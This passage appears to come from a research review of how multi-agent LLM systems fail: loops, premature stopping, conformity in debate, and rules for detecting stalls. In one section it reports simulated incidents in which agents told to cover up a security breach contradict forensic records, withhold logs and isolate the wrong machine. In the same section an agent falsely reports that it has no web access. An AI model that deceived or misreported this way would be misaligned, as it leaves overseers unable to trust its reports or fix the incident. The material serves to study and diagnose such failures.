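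The "context anxiety" of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one cause of premature stopping. An agent can also stop early because it has found an answer that looks good enough. For example, when a shop's database runs out of memory during a flash sale, an IT support agent might report the database as the cause. The real cause is the surge in traffic, so restarting the database helps only until its memory fills up again.

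### MAST, a taxonomy of failures

The best-known attempt to count such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at UC Berkeley published in 2025 and later revised. Six annotators read 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. They had no preset categories, and grouped similar problems until they found no new kinds in further traces. Three annotators then independently labelled the same small batches of traces and clarified the definitions where their labels differed.

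They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Traces can run to thousands of lines, so people couldn't label them all. For the third version of the paper, an LLM labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. The kappa between its labels and human labels was 0.77, lower than the agreement between the human labellers. The percentages below are based on the LLM's labels.

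| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
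| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Terminating prematurely | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. A run can contain several kinds of failure, so the share of runs with repeated steps could be well above 15.7%.

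Repeating steps, failing to recognise that a task is complete and stopping too early together account for 34.3% of the failures. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification accounts for another 17.3%. One ChatDev team wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but didn't check it against the rules of chess.

MAST has no separate mode for livelock, so the guesthouse example would be hard to label. The executors repeat steps, but only because other agents keep undoing their work. An annotator might also blame a missing clarification or an incomplete check. Counts of individual failures can therefore understate problems that arise when several agents each act reasonably.

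The rates are also out of date, and are less useful today than the list of failure modes. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and later models are much better at long tasks. The category shares also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, attributed 41.8% of failures to specification problems, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) still quotes those earlier figures.

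### Two changes to ChatDev

The MAST researchers also tried to repair ChatDev, the simulated software company. ChatDev originally succeeded on 25.0% of tasks with GPT-4o on ProgramDev, a set of small programming projects. In some runs, the chief product officer agent ended a discussion before the team had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only a superior agent could end a conversation, and asked the verifiers to consider unusual cases. The success rate then rose to 34.4%.

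A second version of the workflow let the team repeat its phases to revise the work, instead of going through them only once. The run ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had addressed every review, or when it reached a limit on the number of rounds. The success rate rose to 40.6%.

The paper reports these gains as 9.4% and 15.6%, but they are percentage points. Relative to the original 25.0%, the increases are 38% and 62%. The three success rates match 8, 11 and 13 successes on 32 tasks, so the gains are three and five extra tasks. Even if the final version solved every task the original solved, five extra successes would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

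Both versions changed the rules for ending a conversation, which supports the idea that ChatDev often stopped too early. But longer conversations also use more tokens, and the original ChatDev didn't get the same extra budget. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original already solved 89.6%, which left little room for improvement, and the two versions reached 90.3% and 91.5%. Even the best version failed most of the ProgramDev tasks, and the researchers concluded that a more fundamental redesign was necessary.

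### Repetition in successful runs

A failure mode can be common without being the reason that runs fail, so researchers have to compare failed runs with successful ones to find out which modes matter. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, did this for agents that diagnose IT incidents, where the task is to identify the component that caused an outage from alerts, logs and other records. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, explain that MAST is used on such tasks because a benchmark score shows whether an agent failed but not why.

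Each agent was a single model running in a ReAct loop. Incorrect verification differed most between failed and successful runs:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Step repetition was common in both groups. Jha and colleagues report rates of 71% and 59% for Gemini 3 Flash. Their wording leaves unclear which rate belongs to the successful runs, but the difference is small either way.

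These figures can be used to estimate how well each mode would warn of failure. Suppose half of Gemini 3 Flash's runs fail. A run that contains incorrect verification then has about an 83% chance of having failed (66/(66 + 14)). For a run that contains repeated steps, the chance is either 55% or 45%, depending on which way round the figures are. For Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification raises the chance only to about 66% and 65%, because many of their successful runs contain it too.

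The comparison doesn't prove that better verification would fix the failed runs. If an agent checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it, the run contains an incorrect verification almost by definition. The bad check may have caused the failure, or it may only have missed a mistake that the agent couldn't have corrected anyway.

About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated earlier ones. Most of the duplicates were failed calls that the agent repeated without correcting them. Jha and colleagues found no cases where an agent productively reread data in light of new evidence, which can be a good reason to repeat a call. The agents also often abandoned their stated plans. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in more than half the cases, sometimes because it decided too early that it had found the cause.

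The paper also argues that separating control from reasoning would eliminate system design and verification failures, which it says make up more than two-thirds of those observed. The percentages behind this claim are identical to MAST's published shares, so they are not independent evidence about IT diagnosis.

Its experiment is better evidence. In the proposed system, EoG, an ordinary program tracks which components the model has examined, chooses the next one, and determines when to stop. The model only judges one component at a time, labelling it a cause, a symptom, healthy or undecided. When a judgement changes, the program sends the neighbouring components back to the model to be judged again. This could continue forever if two judgements kept changing in response to each other, so after a set number of changes the program marks the component as inconclusive.

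The main measure was how well the agents identified the right component in most of their three attempts at each of 35 incidents. With GPT-5.1, EoG scored 86.1 out of 100 and ReAct scored 8.6. With Gemini 3 Flash, EoG scored 92.1 and ReAct 74.3. EoG read more than twice as many tokens as ReAct with GPT-5.1, which may explain some of its advantage there, but it read fewer with Gemini 3 Flash and still did better.

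Jha and colleagues also gave the ReAct agents the same procedure as written instructions, without the program to enforce it. The share of true causes found in most attempts, a related measure, fell from 74.3% with ordinary instructions to zero for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 11.4% to 2.9% for GPT-5.1. The models seem to have struggled to do the bookkeeping and the diagnosis at the same time. These results don't show how much of EoG's advantage came from avoiding repetition, since the program also made the search more systematic.

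These rates are more recent than MAST's, but the models tested are no longer the strongest available. Gemini 3 Flash had fewer failures of most kinds than the two weaker models, so the best current models may well repeat themselves less. That is a guess from three models, and we can't tell from it whether the best models also verify their work better on harder tasks.

### The 63 production incidents

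Liu cites a catalogue of 63 agent failures in production, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The catalogue, from Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026), covers only cases in which agents used more money or tokens than they should have.

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "budget". The resulting catalogue has 110 entries from 2023 to 2026: 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code's context compaction.

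Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, drawn from 12 projects. This count covers all entries, not just the 63 incidents. The grouping by cause is uncertain because two people agreed only moderately on the mechanism behind each entry (κ = 0.44), though they agreed well on whether it was a bug report, a feature request or something else (κ = 0.84).

Eleven entries involve delegation, which can fail much like the guesthouse livelock, with every agent following a sensible rule. Suppose an orchestrator starts several subagents that share a budget. Each checks that enough money is left before any of the others has paid, and then they all spend. In a test of this situation, the agents overspent in all 30 runs when nothing coordinated the checks, but never when a lock made them check and pay one at a time.

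The catalogue shows that such overruns recur across independently developed projects, but we can't infer from it how common they are, because Khan looked for projects and issues that mentioned them. The catalogue also contains no overrun that a project prevented before a user had paid, but this means little because people rarely complain about prevented overruns.

Liu uses the 63 incidents to support a broader theory that agent systems inevitably become more disordered as they run and that their silent failures are not software defects. The catalogue is weak evidence for this. Developers fixed several of the problems within a day or two, and one user traced an overrun to the exact code change that caused it, so at least some of these loops were ordinary bugs. The loops also caused visible bills, which makes them poor examples of silent failure.

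## Agents that disagree, ignore criticism or agree too soon

A runaway loop eventually leads to a noticeably high bill, but a team of agents that settles on a wrong answer ends its run normally, often with every agent in agreement, so the only warning may be in the messages. The planner and critic may openly disagree, an agent may accept a criticism without acting on it, the answer may change from round to round, or the agents may agree while an error remains.

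### Open conflict

Suppose the guesthouse planner wants the site to place a hold on a guest's card at booking and take the money on arrival, because the owner has asked that nobody pay in advance. The critic rejects this because the payment provider releases such holds after seven days, and most guests book months ahead. The planner has read the owner's request and the critic has read the provider's documentation, but neither looks at the other's source. The trace shows them repeating the same two positions every round, each with a good reason.

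Conflicting instructions can also keep agents from resolving a dispute, especially when they work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents, tools and private instructions. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work with a shared goal to contract negotiations between opposed parties. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

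In one simulated security incident, the agent in command had instructions to cover up the cause. It reported an event that contradicted the forensics agent's records, then refused to share the log entry for it. The forensics agent replied that the accounts conflicted. The two agents then filed separate reports that gave different causes.

### Criticism that changes nothing

In another incident, an analyst's logs showed that an intruder had come through a machine called vpn-gw-2, but the lead agent, which was also covering up, isolated vpn-gw-1. The analyst pointed out the mismatch and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2. The lead refused and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own report. The analyst named the right machine in its written account but entered the wrong one in the field that counted. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the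 release agent shipped the code anyway because nothing in the system made a "BLOCK" verdict stop a release.

Models can fail to use criticism even when they have no incentive to ignore it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models as large as Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick did not fully incorporate external feedback. The researchers ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but could not explain the failure.

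When an agent ignores criticism, the trace shows it acknowledging the objection and then producing an unchanged plan, file or action. Comparing the work before and after the criticism is therefore more informative than reading the agent's reply.

### Answers that keep switching

Agents that revise their answers at the same time can swap positions. If one answers A and the other B, and each convinces the other, they will still disagree in the next round, with their answers reversed. This can stall the team even though, unlike in a livelock, neither agent undoes the other's work.

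Agents sometimes switch answers without any influence from other agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions separately, then reconsider the ones they disagreed on. When the copies reconsidered alone, with no new information, 37% of their answers changed. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

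In the trace, agents return to earlier answers, or the majority keeps changing, without new evidence. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a single unanimous round in such a run may be a coincidence, with the agents disagreeing again in the next round.

### Agreement that hides an error

Agents can treat agreement as evidence. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid a calculation. In one group, the only agent with web access tried a blocked browsing tool, never tried the command line, and reported that it couldn't look anything up. A different agent with the same access found the answer from the command line. False reports like this can lead a whole team to conclude that nobody has access and stop trying.

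The researchers relied partly on automatic tagging, so they may have missed some checks. Checks did happen when the system required them, for example when a program compared two results and failed the round because the results differed too much.

In a typical trace of false agreement, the agents grow more confident and repeat their arguments without adding new sources. They may also drop an objection from an early round without answering it.

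An agent can also adopt the majority's answer while its internal states still reflect the reasoning behind its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of answers switched, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the internal states of agents that gave in still represented the unspoken step, here Spain, more strongly than an unrelated country. However, a model can work out the country from the question alone, so this doesn't prove that the agents held a private opinion.

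In a related test, Ni and Zou hid an agent's own earlier answer from it, and Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time, compared with 8% when it could see the answer. A harness that clears the context between rounds might therefore make some agents much easier to sway.

### A count of 3,211 failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often such problems occur. In most of their teams, three, five or seven agents answered alone, then read each other's answers, reasons and stated confidence for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer. Some teams also had tools, assigned roles or an active supervisor. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, on tasks covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, multi-step questions and programming.

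Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each of the 3,211 traces and proposed tags with supporting evidence. It then sorted the tags into categories with help from GPT-4.1-mini and some manual editing. Three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen traces. The automatic labels matched theirs well, with an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones.

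| Failure | Traces | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Premature consensus | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Lock-in on an early answer (a form of premature consensus) | 571 | 17.8% |
| Oscillating answers | 834 | 26.0% |
| Failing to resolve a disagreement that agents noticed | 631 | 19.7% |
| Agreement masking an unresolved conflict (a form of premature consensus) | 153 | 4.8% |
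| Refusing to revise despite counterarguments | 5 | 0.2% |

A trace can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These agents were far more likely to agree without checking, or to receive a correction and carry on as before, than to insist on their own position, which they did very rarely.

It is less clear how much premature consensus contributes to failure. Pitre and colleagues found it in 71% of failed debates and 20% of a sample of 500 successful ones, after adjusting for the mix of tasks. But the model that labelled the failures was told to explain what went wrong, whereas the successes were labelled blind to the outcome, so the true gap is probably smaller.

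Another part of the same study suggests it could be much smaller. A model labelled 304 debates without knowing their outcomes. The debates came in pairs on the same question, one right and one wrong. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. Agents may often agree without checking, which does harm mainly when the early answer is wrong. Quick agreement was a good sign overall. Debates that ended after one round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones, presumably because the shorter debates were on easier questions.

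Debate mostly preserved the initial majority's answer. When that answer was right, it stayed right about 91% of the time. When it was wrong, the team corrected it in about a third of cases. A correct minority was less likely to prevail in larger teams. In teams of three, it prevailed in about 41% of the cases where it could have corrected the answer (7.9 out of every 19.2), compared with about 12% in teams of seven (2.5 out of every 20.2).

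Giving agents access to supporting documents helped far more than changing the team structure. It cut the failure rate on multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures and assigning roles had no detectable effect.

### Agents persuaded out of right answers

Hao and colleagues tried to separate persuasion from ordinary instability. They set aside the answers that changed when an agent reconsidered alone, which left 3,277 stable ones. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the answers, without the reasons for them. In another 487, it switched only when it could also read the reasons.

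| Agent switched after seeing | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Their reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the agents' first answers and 77.35% after they reconsidered alone. After they read each other's reasoning, the vote was again right 77.35% of the time, but the system had used 57% more tokens.

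Agents were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when they were given plausible but wrong reasons for it. In a test on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give way, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when another agent only stated it and 87% when the agent gave a wrong argument specific to the question. The same change raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. A mistaken critic can therefore mislead other agents more often if it explains its reasoning well.

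Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to switch to think independently. This reduced both harmful and helpful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured what discussion does to the value of a vote. Three copies of the same small open-weight model debated, while another three reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

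3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. That is three if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had first disagreed, three debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, which means that ρ was above 0.9. Three agents reconsidering alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

In a three-round test, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers for two of the three models, and the result for the third was inconclusive. With debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered alone. An orchestrator that takes unanimous answers to be correct will therefore accept more wrong ones if the agents have talked to each other.

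An agent may also decide to switch answers before it writes its reasons. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the switches in debates were already settled at that point, compared with 22% of the changes agents made when reconsidering alone.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, and each ran copies of a single model, usually a small or old one. Agents may find it easier to distinguish a critic that has a test result from one that has only a convincing argument.

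### The same model organised in five ways

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They varied how the agents worked together but not the model, the tools or the shared prompt template. The agents could see past market prices but couldn't search the web.

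The error in the table is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The other columns show three forecasts on which the set-ups disagreed most, all for events that happened.

| Set-up | Error | Cost per forecast | Oil reaches $100 | Actress gets Oscar nomination | Bills win by 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
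| Pipeline of researcher, analyst and forecaster | 0.153 | $0.36 | 85% | 83–87% | 25% |
| Separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 | 58% | 83–87% | 50% |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 | 55% | 83–87% | 50% |
| Debate with peer critique | 0.170 | $0.23 | 12% | 83–87% | 50% |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Market price | 0.152 | n/a | 59% | 87% | 50% |

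Nechepurenko and Shuvalov interpret the oil forecast as a case where peer critique suppressed a correct minority view. The agents that criticised each other ended at 12%, while separate agents using the same model averaged 58%. Their interpretation fits the evidence on conformity, but the paper doesn't give each debater's first forecast, so it is unclear whether there was a minority or how large it was. On the Oscar nomination, the agents that had to agree started from varied positions and converged on 35%.

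The pipeline showed false confidence in the American football forecast. The other four set-ups answered 50% because they had no useful information. The pipeline's researcher and analyst wrote something anyway, and the forecaster treated it as grounds for a firm 25%. Each stage received finished work from the one before and could not send it back. Yet the pipeline had the lowest average error of the five, and making a firm forecast helped it on the oil question.

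The three cases are the most extreme of the 100, so they show what can happen but not how often. None of the differences in average error was statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that confirming even the largest would take about 500 forecasts. Averaging separate forecasts cost less than half as much as debate and did at least as well.

### Ways to settle a conflict

When agents disagree, somebody or something has to decide, and every rule has its own typical mistake.

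| Rule | Works best when | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The critic has a veto | A missed fault would be costly or irreversible, and the critic rarely rejects sound work | Good work never gets through |
| The planner decides | The critic sees only part of the task | The planner overrides a correct objection |
| The agents vote | They answered separately and are usually right | The majority outvotes the one agent with the decisive fact |
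| An outside test decides | The dispute is about something a program can check | Faulty work passes because the test checks the wrong thing |
| A person decides | The dispute is about preferences, money or permission | The person answers late, or approves without seeing the evidence |

A critic can veto an action only if the software enforces its decision. The security agent's "BLOCK" was only advice, but a release program that required the agent's approval before running would have stopped the malicious package. With a veto, every false alarm also stops the work, so a veto suits a sound verifier better than an LLM critic with a long list of criteria.

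Letting the planner decide worked in the call-centre system, where the optimiser could see that another step already met the critic's demand. This approach depends on the agent in charge knowing more than its critic. Even then, teams may not defer to the expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even after being told who that was. They compromised instead of deferring, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also protected them against a member that gave deliberately bad input, so always deferring to one agent could weaken that protection.

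Votes are most informative before the agents have read each other's answers. Instead of voting, agents can talk until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes three consensus thresholds (more than half, more than two-thirds, and everyone) from four voting methods, including ranking the options and dividing 25 points among them.

Whether consensus or voting works better depends on the task and the model. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compared them on questions about a text, some of which had no answer. Consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, perhaps because several agents had to accept an invented answer before it could pass. Voting did better overall because most questions had an answer. On legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters.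 It also found that voting was significantly better for models with about 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or dominant argument.

When something independent can check the answers, nobody has to decide which agent to believe. Hao and colleagues conclude that debate is easiest to justify in these cases. Rules can also make deception pointless. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' auctions, dishonest agents gained nothing because the program always awarded the sale to the highest authorised bid.

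The dispute over card holds needs two of these rules. The agents can use the payment provider's test mode to check whether a hold lapses after seven days. If it does, only the owner can decide whether to charge guests in advance or accept the risk of unpaid stays. A vote among the agents would be a poor way to answer either question. The case for asking the owner rests on the owner's authority, since the experiments above don't test decisions by people.

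### When disagreement helps

Disagreement is most useful when an agent has something the others lack. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tasks with a company database, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.95 when one agent in the team had permission to make the required changes. The gain came more from access than from argument, but the team still had to find the right agent and ask it.

A single correct agent often fails to persuade the others. Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when none did, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. Groups can also fail when information is divided among their members. The five agents choosing a candidate, for example, rarely shared what only some of them knew. Asking each agent to list its sources and unique facts before it sees any conclusions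 might help, but these experiments didn't test that.

The evidence for mixing models is weaker. Song's reviewers from two companies found partly different errors, but they may also have differed in skill. Pitre and colleagues report that same-model teams had more trouble recovering from errors and mixed teams had more trouble communicating, but the two kinds of team answered different questions, so the comparison can't show which is better. Hao's and Batra's debates used only copies of one model with the same information, a setup where disagreement should help least. Their results are a good reason not to have copies of one model debate a question, but they are only weak evidence against using a critic that runs on another model or can run its own tests.

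## Detecting a stuck loop and deciding when to stop

Agents can keep working without making progress, and they can all agree on a wrong answer, so the harness needs its own rules for ending a loop. These rules can end a loop that would have succeeded (a false stop) or let a stuck loop continue (a missed stall).

### Caps on rounds, tokens and money

The simplest rule stops a run when it reaches a fixed number of steps, tokens or dollars. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 steps as an example. A cap on the whole run ends every stall eventually, but often late. The guesthouse livelock takes four turns per cycle, so a 50-turn cap would let it repeat 12 times and use about 1.5 million tokens. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap also has to cover the path that repeats. The guesthouse limit on attempts per assignment didn't cover that path, so it never ended the livelock.

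Caps stop some hard tasks too early. A cap that 95% of past successful runs stayed within can be expected to cut off about 5% of similar runs that would have succeeded, and more if the new tasks are harder. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* reports that teams needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school mathematics problems and 4.1 on competition problems. A cap of four rounds would therefore be generous for the school problems but too tight for many of the competition problems.

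### Repeated actions

A harness can detect a stall sooner by comparing each action with earlier ones. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. In its example, an agent counting groups of servers searched three times for an unvisited server. It didn't mark the server it found as visited, so each search returned the same one.

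Developers choose different thresholds. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags three identical calls in consecutive turns, which occurred in 12.4% of one model's runs. It also flags consecutive passages of reasoning that are more than 75% similar. GenBrain AI, a company that runs teams of agents, allows five failed repeats.

A rule that checks only consecutive calls would miss the guesthouse livelock, because other agents act between repairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a broader rule that looks for the same call anywhere in a recent window of actions. That would catch the orchestrator running the same tests in every cycle, but it would also flag a healthy run that tests the site after every edit. Comparing results as well, as *DeLoop* does, removes some of these false alarms. But if the tests report "12 passed" after each of two edits, the second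 report still looks like a repeat, even though it covers new code.

Combining two checks can reduce false stops. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate desktop programs, first applies a fixed rule that treats clicks close together as the same action. If the rule finds a repeating pattern, a model has to confirm that the run is stuck before the system tries to recover. Suppose 5 of every 100 runs are stuck, and the rule flags 90% of those and 5% of the healthy ones. The rule then raises about nine alarms, and roughly half are false. If the model confirms 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones, about five alarms remain, and 81% of them are true. But the two checks together miss 19% of the stuck runs, compared with 10% for the rule alone.

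A detector can also learn what normal runs look like. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) trains a small neural network to reproduce records of each agent's running time, token use and similar measurements, and raises an alarm when the network reproduces a new record badly. This can reveal repetition that exact comparisons would miss, but it may also flag a healthy job that is unusually long.

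### Comparing states of the shared work

An action that failed once can be worth repeating after the situation has changed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state. It identifies each state by a short key built from facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. The key leaves out the history and the step number because these change even in a loop. Once the count reaches a threshold, a language model takes over for at most two actions from the faster model that normally chooses them.

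For the guesthouse, the key could be the results of all the tests. The harness would first have to turn the critic's complaint into a test that tries to book a room for a past date. The livelock then looks like this:

| Point in the run | Past-date test | Payment test | Next assignment | Times proposed in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | Fails | Passes | Booking executor adds a date check | 1 |
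| After turn 3 | Passes | Fails | Payment executor repairs the payment test | 1 |
| After turn 5 | Fails | Passes | Booking executor adds a date check | 2 |

If the harness blocks the second identical assignment, the livelock ends after one cycle, which takes six minutes and uses 120,000 tokens. Allowing one retry doubles both figures, but that is still far less than the 9.6 million tokens used if the loop runs unattended all night. The harness can then give both tests to one executor and accept only a change that passes both. Having both requirements gives that executor a good chance of finding the fix.

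The key determines which mistakes to expect. A key that includes the exact code could miss this livelock, because the booking executor may write the check differently each time. A key with only the test results can cause a false stop when an executor is partway through a large repair that hasn't yet changed any test results.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests raising an alarm when the state hasn't changed for several steps. That wouldn't work here, because each repair changes the state. An agent may also return to an old state to try another route, so *TIDE* (2026) counts a loop only when the agent repeats a whole cycle immediately after completing it. It divides the number of actions in such repeats by the total number of actions. For 80 cycles of the guesthouse livelock, the ratio would be 79/80, or about 99%.

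Some stalls never return to an earlier state. The harness can catch these by recording the best result so far and raising an alarm if nothing beats it for a set number of turns. This rule would also catch the guesthouse agents, because they never pass both disputed tests. The limit needs to be fairly long, because sound work on a large change can also go many turns without passing another test.

### Magentic-One's two loops

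Another approach is to ask a language model whether the team of agents is stuck. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system for web, file and programming tasks that does this. An orchestrator directs four other agents, using an outer loop for the plan and an inner loop for the steps.

In the outer loop, the orchestrator writes a task ledger. This lists known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, followed by a plan that assigns steps to agents. In the inner loop, it keeps a progress ledger by answering five questions before each step:

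- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a counter goes up by one. When the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop and returns to the outer loop, where it considers what went wrong and what it has learned, and revises the ledger and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start on the new plan. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts.

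The counter lets the team recover from small errors without a new plan. A model can also recognise that three differently worded messages make the same failed request, which exact comparison can't do. But the model's judgement can be wrong, and an orchestrator that has misinterpreted the task may report progress where there is none. Because the agents clear their contexts, the guesthouse team could repeat its livelock under a new plan unless the ledger records why the date check and the payment test conflict.

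Magentic-One completed 38% of the tasks on GAIA, a test of general assistants. That score was competitive in 2024 but is far below what agents can do now. Magentic-One's design is still a clear example of separating the decision to replan from the decision to give up.

### Drafts that have stopped changing

Loops that revise a text can stop when the revisions no longer change its meaning. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this with a writer that drafts an answer and a critic that comments on it. After each draft, a small model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between draft t and the one before it is

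d = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

where e is the embedding and d is 0 when the two point in the same direction. The loop stops when d has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. This patience window of two rounds keeps one unusually small revision from ending the loop. It is useful because distances shrank on average but fell steadily in only about 5% of runs. On one question about plant names, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft.

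The full version also stops when the critic approves, when a judge's quality score fails to rise, or when the loop reaches six rounds. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts. The questions required facts from several passages, which the agents received. The baseline quality score was 0.670 out of 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Quality score |
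|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | baseline | baseline |
| Small distance twice in a row | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | no change | no change |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full version | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. A plain cap of three rounds saved more tokens at the same quality, so the experiment doesn't show that measuring distance is better than a well-chosen cap. The full version stopped sooner than the distance rule but used more than twice as many tokens as always running six rounds, because it ran a judge after every draft.

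Keeping the first draft scored highest of the practical rules, probably because the answers were short and left little to revise. The last row shows that a later draft was often better, but none of the practical rules selected it. Some of that 0.115 is luck, since it comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The writer, critic and judge also used the same small Llama model. Tasks with longer answers would be a better test.

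The distance rule can stop the loop just before a revision that would have fixed an error. Changing a price from $54 to $50 hardly alters the meaning of a page, so two rounds of minor edits could end the loop with the wrong price still there. The rule also misses a loop that alternates between two very different answers, because every distance is large. *TASR* (2026), a method for agents that search for evidence, guards against early stops. It stops only if the answer repeats and the model's confidence, adjusted using earlier data, is high enough.

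### Agreement that lasts

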